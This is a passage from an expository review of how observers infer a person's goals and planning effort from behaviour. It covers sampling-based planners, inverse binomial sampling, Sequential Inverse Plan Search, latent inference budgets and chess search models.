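Experimenters could also vary how long people have to think. If a person's noise comes from taking few samples, her judgments should become less variable as she takes more. If it comes from a fixed error in how she has represented the problem, more thinking won't reduce it. But if the representation changes randomly from moment to moment and she averages over those changes, more time will reduce the noise just as it does with sampling. Then the two theories are nearly the same, and only finer details, such as a tendency to miss rare outcomes, could distinguish them.

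Asking people for several responses about the same question would help to identify response noise. If a woman bases her estimate of the chance of rain, her decision about an umbrella and her confidence on the same samples, she should be more likely to take the umbrella when her estimate is unusually high. Independent errors in each response would not produce this link. Zhu and colleagues designed their sampling model to predict such responses together, along with how long people take to give them. A noisy representation could also produce the link if it stayed the same across responses, so researchers would need to combine this test with one of the others.

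Experimenters could look for hidden rules by repeating long runs of trials instead of single questions. If a person's answers depend on the last ten questions and their outcomes, repeating all ten in the same order should make her more consistent than repeating only the current question. Any remaining inconsistency would have to come from something the experimenters had not repeated, such as her mood or the samples she happened to draw.

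## Inferring a goal by simulating how the person planned

To infer someone's goal, an observer needs to know how probable the observed behaviour would be under each goal the person might have. For the photographer this is easy to work out, because the chance that none of her five imagined rentals ends in a loss is 0.99⁵. For most planning, the calculation is harder. Suppose an observer sees a courier leave a depot by bicycle and wants to know which of three addresses she is heading for. The courier calls a few routes to mind, takes the shortest of them, and thinks again if she meets a closed road. A program that plans like this is easy to write, and each run produces one possible journey. But to calculate the chance that she turns left at the first junction, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of every set of routes she might have thought of, and on a realistic map there are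 far too many sets to do this.

### Counting simulated matches

An obvious remedy is to run the program many times and count the outcomes. If 30 of 100 simulated couriers bound for the first address turn left, the observer puts the probability of a left turn at 30%. This works well for a single turn, but for a whole journey the observer has to multiply the probabilities of all the courier's turns, or equivalently add their logarithms. If no simulated courier makes one of those turns, its estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the observer rules out that address for good, however well it explains the rest of the journey.

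With few runs, this is almost certain to happen. Suppose the courier makes 100 choices that each have a true probability of 10%, and the observer runs the program ten times for each. Any one choice has a 65% chance of at least one match, but the chance that all 100 are matched is about one in four quintillion. The estimated probability of the whole journey would still be right on average, because it would almost always be zero but very occasionally be far too high.

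One way to avoid the zeros is to add one to both numbers. If m of M runs match, the observer uses

log((m + 1)/(M + 1)).

This makes rare actions look more probable than they are. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, compare the problem to losing 100 times in a row on a slot machine. The player can tell that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. That hardly matters for deciding whether to play again, but the logarithms of those two probabilities differ by 2.3. With 100 runs per action, each action with a true probability of 0.5% or less adds an error of at least one point to the total. Researchers often treat a difference of five to ten points as strong evidence for one explanation over another, so a few such actions could reverse their conclusion.

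### Running until the first match

Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend letting the number of runs vary. For each action, the observer runs the program until it produces that action. If this happens on run K, the estimated log-probability is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or zero if the first run matches. A match on the second run gives −1, and a match on the fourth gives −1.83. The method is called inverse binomial sampling, and statisticians have known since 1959 that its estimates are right on average.

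To see why, let p be the true probability of the action. The term 1/j enters the sum only if the first j runs all fail to match, which has probability (1 − p)^j. The average estimate is therefore

−Σ (1 − p)^j / j, summing over j = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

and this is the standard series for the logarithm of p.

The method needs 1/p runs on average, which is two for an action with a probability of 50% and 200 for one with a probability of 0.5%. Each estimate is noisy, but its variance never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Over 100 actions, the standard deviation of the total is at most 12.8 points. That would still be too much for a close comparison, but averaging ten repeats reduces it to about four. Bias is harder to remove because averaging repeats doesn't reduce it. It also grows in proportion to the number of actions, whereas the standard deviation grows only with the square root.

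Van Opheusden and colleagues tested inverse binomial sampling on a model of how people play a four-in-a-row version of noughts and crosses. The modelled player looks several moves ahead, scores each move by the patterns it creates, and ignores moves that look much worse than the best one. Her planning is itself random, because her scores contain errors and she sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers simulated 100 moves by players with known settings and tried to recover those settings. Counting matches underestimated the noise in the players' scores even with 100 runs per move, while inverse binomial sampling estimated it accurately with a quarter as many. Counting underestimates the noise because, with the add-one correction and 100 runs, it never puts a move's probability below 1 in 101, so a model with too little noise is barely penalised for failing to produce the moves players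 made. For one setting, how often players overlook a pattern, inverse binomial sampling was no more accurate than counting.

If the modelled person would never do what the real person did, the program runs forever. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest either stopping once an explanation has become hopeless or assuming that the person responds completely at random, say, 1% of the time. The second solution makes the observer's inference practical by adding a little response noise to a model whose noise was all in the planning.

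A more serious limitation is that the observer must be able to simulate each action given everything that came before. This is simple in the game, where the modelled player makes a new plan at every move. The courier, however, may be following a route she chose ten minutes ago. To simulate her next turn, the observer must know that route, which is as hidden as her destination.

### A random route planner as the model of the agent

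One solution is to infer the plan and the goal together. In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017), Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues did this with a route planner of the kind that robots and video games use. The planner picks random points on a map and grows a tree of connected paths towards them from the starting position, discarding any branch that would cross an obstacle. When a branch has a clear line to the goal, the planner has found a route. It then makes N small random changes to the route and keeps those that shorten it. It repeats the whole process R times, and the agent follows the shortest route at a constant speed.

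R and N set the agent's inference budget, the amount of computation it spends before moving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the planner 60 times at each of several settings. With one restart and no refinement, the agent took many different routes. With one restart and 1,000 refinements, its routes were smooth, but it often went the wrong way round an obstacle, because small changes can't move a route to the other side. With ten restarts and 1,000 refinements, it nearly always took the shortest route.

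An agent with R restarts is a sample-based agent that runs R random searches for a plan and keeps the best one it finds, like the person who picks the best of a few outfits that come to mind. Suppose a random search finds the short way round a building 30% of the time. An agent with one restart then takes the long way 70% of the time, and one with ten restarts takes it 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). These rates are the same whether the long way is ten metres longer or 500. Under the softmax rule, the choice would depend heavily on the extra distance and not at all on how hard the short way is to find.

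The observer infers the goal by repeated simulation. She guesses a goal and runs the planner to get a path to it. She then draws another goal from her prior, runs the planner again, and compares how well the two paths fit the positions she has seen. She decides whether to switch to the new goal by the same rule the woman used to move between possible numbers of dots, so over many steps, the fraction of steps she spends on each goal roughly matches its posterior probability.

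This works without a formula for the planner because the planner's probabilities cancel. Write g and z for the current goal and path, g′ and z′ for the proposed ones, and F(z) for the probability of the observed positions if the agent followed path z. The rule for switching depends on the ratio

[P(g′) P(z′ | g′) F(z′)] / [P(g) P(z | g) F(z)] × [P(g) P(z | g)] / [P(g′) P(z′ | g′)] = F(z′) / F(z).

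The first fraction compares how probable the two explanations are. The second corrects for how often the observer would propose each one. Since she proposes paths by running the planner, P(z | g) and P(z′ | g′) appear in both fractions and cancel, so she never has to calculate them. She does need a formula for F, so the model assumes small random errors in the measured positions. The agent itself follows its path exactly, so all the randomness in its behaviour comes from planning.

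Cusumano-Towner and colleagues applied the method to a simulated drone flying near a walled enclosure. When the enclosure had openings at the top and bottom and the drone flew past the bottom one, the inferred goals were all outside the enclosure, since a drone with a goal inside could have taken a much shorter path. When the researchers closed the bottom opening but kept the flight path the same, many of the inferred goals were inside, because going round to the top was now a sensible way in. The planner used ten restarts and 1,000 refinements, so the observer model assumed that the drone rarely plans badly.

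Repeated simulation is slow when the planner is unpredictable. In another test, the modelled drone flew to a random waypoint first on half of its journeys. Nearly every simulated path then went through the wrong waypoint and fitted the observed path badly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 runs of the planner to guess the waypoint from the path, and corrected for the network's biases with importance sampling weights. This gave accurate results in about a tenth of a second per sample, while repeated simulation was still inaccurate after a similar time.

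Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their examples as preliminary. Their only test with real people used video of two colleagues walking around tables. The estimated probability that the two were heading for the same place rose from 0.63 after a short stretch of video to 0.82 after a longer one. The judgments of 30 people who watched the video followed the same trend.

*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) used a similar random planner for agents that think about each other. A chaser on a map of Bremen imagines routes that a runner might take, and each imagined runner imagines where the chaser might go. The chaser weights each of her own sampled routes by the exponential of how long the runner would be in view, then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Her choice therefore varies both because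 the sampled routes vary and because she makes a softmax-like choice among them.

### Planning a little, acting and planning again

The drone plans its whole journey before it moves, but people often plan a few steps, carry them out and then plan some more, which can lead them into dead ends. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the agent as planning this way.

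Their agent has a goal, such as collecting the blue gem in a maze where each key opens one door and then disappears. It draws a random search budget, the largest number of states it will examine. In most of their tests, the average budget was 38 states, but about 12% of searches stopped after ten or fewer. For each state it could examine next, the agent estimates the length f of a plan through that state by adding the steps needed to reach it to a rough guess at the distance from there to the goal. It examines a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). When the budget runs out, it follows the plan that leads to the last state it selected, step by step. It draws a new budget when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

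The softmax rule exp(−f/γ) governs which state the agent considers next while planning, not which action it takes, and the agent carries out its plans without error. In the main tests γ was 0.1, so a state that made the plan look one step longer was only 1/22,000 as likely to be considered next. Most of the agent's mistakes therefore came from stopping its planning early and from its rough distance estimates, which ignored walls and locked doors. For example, an agent with one key might use it on the nearest door because the gem is just beyond, and only then find a second door in the way.

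To infer the goal, the observer keeps a collection of weighted hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a plan that an agent with that goal might have made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the method Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Whenever the agent moves, the observer does three things:

1. If a hypothesis has no plan for the current step, she runs the planner to extend it.
2. She works out where the agent should now be under each hypothesis.
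3. She multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of what she saw, given that predicted state.

A goal's probability is its share of the total weight. Suppose the observer has ten plans for each of three gems and the agent turns towards a door. If six of the blue-gem plans, one of the yellow-gem plans and none of the red-gem plans predicted the turn, the blue gem now has a probability of about 6/7, or 86%.

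Plans that predicted something else keep a little weight, because the model allows for errors in what the observer sees. In the maze, a plan that puts the agent one square from its observed position loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to one that gets the position right. This observation noise only partly solves the problem of having no matches, because if none of the plans predicted the turn, the weights depend on which plan was least wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore drop hypotheses with very low weights, copy the better ones, and sometimes revise a hypothesis by planning again from about the point where it went wrong.

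The observer also saves work by planning only as far ahead as it assumes the agent planned. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for comparison, instead calculates the value of every action in every state for each possible goal, then applies the softmax rule to those values. The largest of their test problems, which concerned attacks on computer servers, had about 10³⁰ states, so they tried two versions of the standard method. One examined states at random. The other was given the states the agents would visit, which no observer would have in practice. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the agent's journey, and the average computing time per step.

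| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Softmax method, states examined at random | Softmax method, told the states in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

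The usable softmax method did badly in three of the four tasks because it ran out of time, not because softmax describes the agents poorly. Its scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with 20 are no better than guessing. It beat Sequential Inverse Plan Search in the taxi task, where it could finish, and the softmax version that knew the states in advance beat Sequential Inverse Plan Search in all four tasks. Another method, which works out the best remaining plan for every goal at every step, was also highly accurate on many paths but took up to 30 times as long. The results therefore support Sequential Inverse Plan Search more as a fast way to infer goals than as a better theory of behaviour. The speed comparison is itself rough, because the methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages.

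Sequential Inverse Plan Search gave the true goal a higher probability early on. Halfway through the block task, it gave the right word an average probability of 83%, compared with 29% for the softmax method that knew the states in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that when the randomness lies in planning, one plan accounts for a whole run of actions, so a few actions can be strong evidence for it. The softmax method's settings probably contributed too. It used an inverse temperature of 1, valued reaching the goal at 1, and reduced that value by 10% for each step of delay. Even one step from the goal, going forward is then worth 1 and turning back 0.81, so the modelled agent is only exp(0.19) ≈ 1.2 times as likely to go forward. An observer who expects the agent to turn back nearly as often as it goes forward will learn little from any one step.

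The imperfect paths in these tests came from the same model that the observer used, which also gave Sequential Inverse Plan Search an advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues checked how much this mattered by using paths from other sources. On paths from a fairly reliable softmax agent, the method ranked the true goal first 58% of the time in the maze and 82% with the blocks, compared with 73% and 87% on paths from agents that matched the observer's model. On paths from five real people, the figures were 79% and 73%. These last results are encouraging, but five people are too few to show that the method works for people in general.

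### What observers make of a mistake

The two kinds of noise lead to very different conclusions when an agent changes course. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, an agent picks up a key, heads for the yellow gem, then turns round to fetch a second key that it needs for the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search immediately rates the blue gem as the more likely goal, because few plans for the yellow gem include the detour. The softmax method still favours the yellow gem for some time, because its rule allows an agent to undo its own steps by chance.

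The difference is larger when the agent makes its goal unreachable. In another example, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short search that ignores doors would lead it there. The softmax method had favoured the red gem, and its estimates stop changing once the agent can no longer reach any gem.

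Eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 0.51 with those of the softmax method.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the model and tested it on more people. They kept the random planning budgets and noisy search, and added random mistakes about the goal and in carrying out actions. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or recover from an earlier confusion. It may also carry out a random action that it hadn't planned.

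In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent in 16 mazes and picked the gem or gems it was most likely to want. In the second, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and picked from five words. The full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 and 0.86, higher than those of a softmax model or of versions with one kind of mistake removed. When the agent stacked "paer", people were confident that it meant "pear". The softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

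In the block task, the version that left out slips was the worst at matching people's judgments. The softmax model also did well on the blocks when the agent had planned badly, perhaps because those mistakes took only one or two moves to undo and so looked like slips. In the maze examples that contained only slips, models that left out planning mistakes did slightly better than the full model.

The fitted settings show that a single softmax rule is an awkward way to describe all these mistakes. Every action subtracted one point, so a step in the wrong direction wasted two. The best inverse temperature for the blocks was 2, which makes a useful step exp(4) ≈ 55 times as likely as a wasted one. For the mazes it was 0.125, which makes a useful step only 1.3 times as likely. Alanqary and colleagues tried no value lower than 0.125, so an even noisier agent might have fitted better. In the full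 model, the best rate of slips was 5% in both tasks, but the best setting for search noise, γ, was 0.5 for the mazes and 0.02 for the blocks.

These experiments measured how people interpret someone else's behavior, not how they plan. Alanqary and colleagues designed the agents' paths to contain particular mistakes, and participants did not navigate the mazes themselves. The results are good evidence that people expect others to plan only a few steps ahead, and an observer who wants to reason as people do should probably expect the same. They are much weaker evidence that real mistakes come from planning only a few steps ahead. People could also infer the goal without understanding the mistake. When asked what had gone wrong, they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time.

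### Later systems and the return of softmax

Sequential Inverse Plan Search needs a list of possible goals, such as five words, but people could have almost any goal. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the observer also samples goals. After each action, she thinks of a few new goals that the scene suggests, such as words that could be completed with the blocks already stacked, and then checks by inverse planning whether the agent's actions make sense for each goal. An agent who wants to spell "pink" would have no reason to put a "t" on top of the "p", so she drops that word even though the letters are there.

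Several projects combined inverse planning with language models in 2025. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a direct successor to Sequential Inverse Plan Search. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes a program that represents the setting and what the person might want or believe. A planning algorithm then estimates the value of each action, and the observer infers the person's goals, beliefs and costs from what she does. These inferences matched people's judgments better than inferences from language models alone. But the modelled person chooses each action by the softmax rule, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. The observer uses planning to calculate those values quickly, and the variability again comes from the choice of action rather than from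 the planning.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, a 2025 paper from an overlapping group, also uses softmax. Ying, Truong and colleagues had 222 people play a treasure hunt in which they could accept a small penalty to watch a better-informed player before moving. The model assumes that the other player favours actions with a low estimated cost for the best remaining plan, and applies the softmax rule to those costs. It predicted well how long people would watch on each map (correlation 0.83), though people watched slightly longer than predicted. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to check that the other player's last step wasn't a mistake.

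Softmax remains attractive partly because the observer no longer has to wait for a simulated courier to make the turn she observed. Once she has a value for each action, she can calculate its probability, which is never zero. But she then treats each departure from the best plan as a separate accident, even if they all follow from one bad plan.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) combines the two approaches to help a robot learn a household task from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text generates possible goals, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size, and a planner evaluates how sensible the demonstration would have been for each goal. The planner searches randomly, and computing the exact probability of a demonstration would require summing over every plan that achieves the goal, so Zandonati and colleagues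 approximate it. For the movements that carry out a plan, they multiply the planner's chance of producing a movement by the exponential of minus the movement's cost, so both sampling and softmax affect the result. In new layouts with new objects, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of a robot that planned with a similar image-and-text model but without this inference.

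*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) models a person's behaviour with short programs instead of a planner. A language model writes programs that could have produced the behaviour, and the observer weights them by how well they predict each action. This suits people following a habit or a script, whose behaviour may reveal little about how they would reach the same goal by another route.

All these methods depend on seeing behaviour that distinguishes between explanations. In an open field, a careful planner and a hasty one both walk straight to the goal, so an observer can't tell them apart. In a maze with a tempting dead end, they often take different paths. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents a method that helps researchers choose which environments to use. It predicts how much an observer would learn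 about the hidden settings of a person's thinking from watching her in each of several environments.

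## Inferring how much a person thought as well as what they want

An observer who infers a goal by simulating a planner has to decide how much planning to simulate. In the drone example the planner always made ten restarts, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew search budgets from a distribution chosen beforehand. But people differ in how much they think, and the same person thinks longer about some choices than others. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) proposed inferring both the amount of planning and the person's goals from behaviour.

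They illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze. The agent walks to a blue star when nothing else is there, and to an orange star when it can easily reach either. In a third maze, the path to the orange star is as long as before but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue one. The softmax rule, applied to the true value of each path, makes the same prediction for the second and third mazes. An observer who saw only the third maze would conclude that the agent prefers blue. An observer who allows for limited search can explain all three trips by a preference for orange, and could help the agent by pointing out the first turn toward the orange star.

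### Summing over a hidden budget

In a latent inference budget model ("latent" means hidden), a person runs a planning algorithm for n steps, stops, and acts on the result. The observer can't see n, so she sums over its possible values. The probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ P(n | η) P(a | s, R, n),

where R stands for the person's rewards and η sets how often that person, or group of people, uses each budget. The observer looks for the R and η that make the whole record of actions most probable.

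Suppose a courier reaches a junction where the left turn leads to a closed road. If she is heading for the station, she turns left 90% of the time when she plans one step ahead and 20% of the time when she plans five. If she is heading for the market, the closed road doesn't matter, and she turns left 90% of the time in both cases. An observer who thinks the two destinations equally likely, and assumes she plans five steps ahead, will infer from a left turn that there is an 82% probability she is heading for the market. If the observer instead thinks she is equally likely to plan one step or five, a courier bound for the station would be expected to turn left 55% of the time, and the probability that she is heading for the market falls to 62%.

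From one turn, the observer can't tell whether the courier was hasty or had a different destination. With many turns, the observer can learn the destination from junctions where short and long searches lead to the same turn, and the budget from junctions where they don't. But the formula draws a new budget for every action, so if a courier is in a hurry all morning, the model treats each hasty turn as unrelated to the others unless the observer fits a separate η for that morning.

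The sum would be slow to compute if the observer had to restart the planner for every value of n. For budgets of up to 100 steps, that would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which build each step on the last and have an answer ready whenever they stop. The observer runs the planner once for 100 steps and notes, after each step, what the person would have done if they had stopped thinking there.

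### Mazes with simulated agents

The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. An agent with budget n considered every position it could reach in n moves. It estimated each position's value from the exits' rewards and their distances, ignoring walls. It then gave each possible first move the value of the best position that move could lead to, and chose among these moves by the softmax rule. Five agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

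The hidden-budget model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model, 16% for a model that always searched 20 moves ahead, and 5% for one that didn't search at all. The hidden-budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted inverse temperatures hardly differed between agents.

This is a large gain, but the agents were copies of the model that Jacob and colleagues were testing. The softmax model was also a weak baseline, since it did worse than a random guess among four directions, which would be right 25% of the time. One reason may be that it valued each move by the best exit the agent could eventually reach, with no deduction for distance. If the agent can turn back, it can reach the best exit after any first move, so the model values all moves equally.

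Jacob and colleagues fitted the exits' rewards together with the budgets, but report only how well they recovered the budgets. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random. But if this explanation is even partly right, the model inferred how far the agents looked ahead more accurately than what they wanted.

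### Working out which colour a speaker means

The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game between pairs of people. Both players saw three colours, the speaker described one of them, and the pair won if the listener clicked on it. The observer had to infer from the description which colour the speaker meant, so this is a small case of goal inference with real people and a known right answer.

Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. Suppose the speaker wants the listener to pick a bluish purple patch, and another patch is a purer purple. A listener who takes words literally might pick the right patch 50% of the time on hearing "purple" and 80% of the time on hearing "blue". A speaker who reasons one step ahead chooses words in proportion to these chances, so she says "blue" 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8) = 62% of the time. A listener who expects this can then reason about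 the speaker, and so on.

Modelling this reasoning made hardly any difference to accuracy. A purely literal model identified the speaker's colour 83.3% of the time. When Jacob and colleagues grouped pairs of players by how often they won, the hidden-budget model reached 84.0% and a softmax version 83.9%, a difference of about five rounds in a test set of about 4,700. When they grouped rounds by difficulty instead, the hidden-budget model scored 82.7%, worse than the literal model.

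The budgets were easier to interpret than the inverse temperatures. The model described the least successful pairs as entirely literal speakers and the better ones as a mixture of literal and reasoning speakers. It also found reasoning speakers only in the hardest rounds, where the colours were most alike. We would expect this if people think about the listener only when they need to. But the least successful pairs may have thought just as hard but known fewer words for colours.

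### Chess players as tree searchers

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind several of the strongest game-playing programs. The search gradually builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move m with the highest

Q(m) + c P(m) √N / (N(m) + 1).

Q(m) is the average value found so far after move m, P(m) is how often people would play it, N(m) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves. When the search reaches a new position, a neural network estimates who is winning, and the search uses that estimate to update the averages for the moves that led there.

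Suppose there are two possible moves, a common one that people play 90% of the time and a rare one that they play 10% of the time. The search has tried the common move eight times, with an average value of 0.1, and the rare move once, with a value of 0.3. With c = 1, the common move scores 0.40 and the rare move 0.45, so the search tries the rare move next. With c = 2, the scores are 0.70 and 0.60, so it tries the common move again. The higher c is, the more the modelled player follows habit rather than what she has calculated.

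In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already found that such a search helps predict people's moves. They started from networks that imitate players of a given rating without looking ahead, then added a search of 50 passes. At the best setting of c, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated 1900. The best c was lower for the stronger players, which is what we would expect if they relied more on calculation.

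In the later study, Jacob and colleagues kept the search but treated its length as the hidden budget. They trained a network on about six million moves, fitted the budgets on another 50,000 and tested the model on 12,040 more. The main comparison model used the same search with a fitted c. The table gives the results of both tests on people, one of which used a version of the colour game where the models predicted which patch the listener clicked.

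| What the models predicted, and how the data were grouped | No reasoning or search | Fitted rival | Hidden budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's colour, by pairs' success | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Speaker's colour, by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Listener's click, by pairs' success | 80.4% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Listener's click, by difficulty | 80.4% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Chess move, by player's rating | 42.06% | 43.77% | 44.17% |
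| Chess move, by opponent's rating | 42.06% | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess move, by time allowed | 42.06% | 43.61% | 44.15% |

In the comparison by player's rating, the model with a hidden budget led by 0.40 percentage points, or about 48 moves. That lead would be about two standard errors if exactly one of the two models was right on 5% of the moves, and about 1.4 standard errors if this happened on 10%. A search with a fixed budget of 100 reached 43.64%, so three-quarters of the improvement over imitation came from searching at all rather than from fitting the budget.

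The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which is encouraging. But the chess experiment did not test whether the method can infer what people want. Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone was trying to win, so they learned the value of positions first and held it fixed while they fitted the budgets.

### Does a larger budget mean more thought?

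The model might assign strong players larger search budgets even if they don't search more. The chess test used the same network for every player to model which moves come to mind, so if a strong player sees better moves at a glance, the model can account for this only by giving her a longer search. This is plausible because classic studies of expertise, which Carlson (2026) reviews in *Matilda*, found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players and differ mainly in which moves they notice.

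*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a chess program built on a network that already takes the player's rating into account. Adding search raised Allie's accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit appeared at ratings of about 2300 and above. This suggests that much of the link between skill and budget could come from better intuition. Calculation clearly matters too for the very best players. Carlson combined a rating-aware network with results from a chess engine and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000 in fast games. Few positions from players below 2800 had engine results attached, so the small gains for these players are not evidence that they don't calculate.

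Allie provides some support for budgets that vary from move to move. It searches longer in positions where its network predicts that a person would think longer. In games against 2,412 people, the average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' was 49 rating points with this variable search, 80 with a fixed-length search that used the same amount of computation, and 127 with no search.

Another way to capture the effects of hurried thinking is to give the model the players' remaining time as an input. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two networks that don't search, and gave only one of them this input. The network with the input was 0.73 points more accurate overall and 2.45 points more accurate when players had under 5% of their time left. In a set of such positions, the blunder rate was 11.6% for people, 11.4% for the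 network with the input, and 9.5% for the network without it. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the input to indicate plenty of time, the first network's blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

An observer with enough recorded games and their clock times can therefore predict rushed play without modelling search. A budget model could still be more useful for cases outside the data, such as predicting what a person would have done in an unfamiliar maze with more time to think. Jacob and colleagues' tests don't show whether such predictions are correct.

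### A limited budget without sampling noise

Thinking too little can lead to consistent mistakes as well as variable ones. Suppose the closed road is six steps beyond the junction. A courier who always looks five steps ahead and takes the route that looks best will turn left every time. A courier who considers three routes that come to mind at random may turn left one day and right the next. Looking one step further would eliminate the first courier's mistake, but considering one more route would make the second courier only somewhat more reliable.

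Jacob and colleagues' maze agents resemble the first courier until they choose. Their search examines every position within range, so an agent with the same budget in the same place always computes the same values. The chess search is also deterministic, despite its name, because it judges positions with a network, whereas older versions played random games to the end. If such an agent chooses differently on two occasions, either its budget has changed or the random rule that selects the final move has produced a different result, which is response noise. The model still has noise of the softmax kind, but applies it to the results of a limited search instead of to the true values.

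### Fitting a hidden number of samples

A sampling version would replace the number of planning steps with the sample size k:

P(a | s) = Σ P(k | η) P(a | s, R, k).

Even with k fixed, the last term now includes sampling noise. Suppose the photographer pictures five rentals half the time and 50 the other half. With a 1% chance of losing the camera, she rents it out on 0.5 × 0.951 + 0.5 × 0.605 = 78% of occasions. Someone who always pictures 25 rentals also rents it out 78% of the time. The observer can tell them apart by changing the chance of loss. At 5%, the photographer rents the camera out 43% of the time and the other person 28%.

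The observer could also find out how much the photographer minds losing the camera. Suppose she always pictures five rentals, the chance of loss is 10%, and she minds losing the camera as much as losing £2,000. At a low fee, one imagined loss puts her off, so she accepts 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Once the fee passes £500, four successful rentals outweigh one loss, and she accepts 92% of the time. The observer can work out from the 59% that k is 5, and then from the jump at £500 that she values the loss at 4 × £500 = £2,000. This assumes that she imagines losses at their true rate. If she imagines them too often, she will accept less often and the observer will overestimate k.

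Part of the computation is as convenient as before, because a run of 50 samples also contains the answer for every smaller k. But according to Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, models in which each sample depends on the last have no formula for the probabilities, so the observer again has to simulate many runs. They use dice to illustrate one way of doing this. Someone hears that several dice added up to 11 and wants to know how many there were. She repeatedly picks a number from two to ten, rolls that many dice, and keeps the number only if the total is 11. About 43% of the numbers she keeps will be threes, and 27% fours.

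The closest recent attempt to fit such a model to people is a study of learning at different ages by Bruckner, Nassar and colleagues (2025), which Castillo, Li and Sanborn describe. People placed a bucket to catch bags dropped by a helicopter that was hidden behind clouds and sometimes moved. In the model, a person draws samples of the helicopter's position in batches and stops when a new batch barely changes how well she can predict the drops. The batch size is a free parameter, and smaller batches can explain why children and older adults more often repeat their last answer or let irrelevant cues sway them. However, the researchers did not have to infer what people wanted, because they knew everyone was trying to catch the bags.

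Work on gambles has a similar gap. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that BEAST averages over a hidden k across a population, with every value up to a maximum equally likely. But BEAST takes the payoffs at face value and doesn't infer what the money is worth to each person.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, inferred a different mental limit, the rate at which an agent forgets. Their simulated agents saw an object that indicated which arm of a maze to enter, but could forget it on the way. The observer tracked what each agent might still remember and recovered its rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 observations. These agents also chose by the softmax rule, and the observer knew their rewards.

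Nobody seems to have fitted both a hidden k and unknown rewards to the same people's choices yet. A study could try this with choices like the photographer's, giving each person several fees and several chances of loss, and repeating each question to separate sampling noise from fixed mistakes.

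## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong kind of noise

Suppose an observer has only ever seen the photographer offered £10 to rent out her camera, with a 1% chance of never getting it back. She accepts this offer 95% of the time. The observer knows the fee and the odds, and wants to estimate L, how much she would mind losing the camera, in pounds. L is actually 2,000, and she accepts so often only because she imagines five rentals, and usually gets the camera back in all of them.

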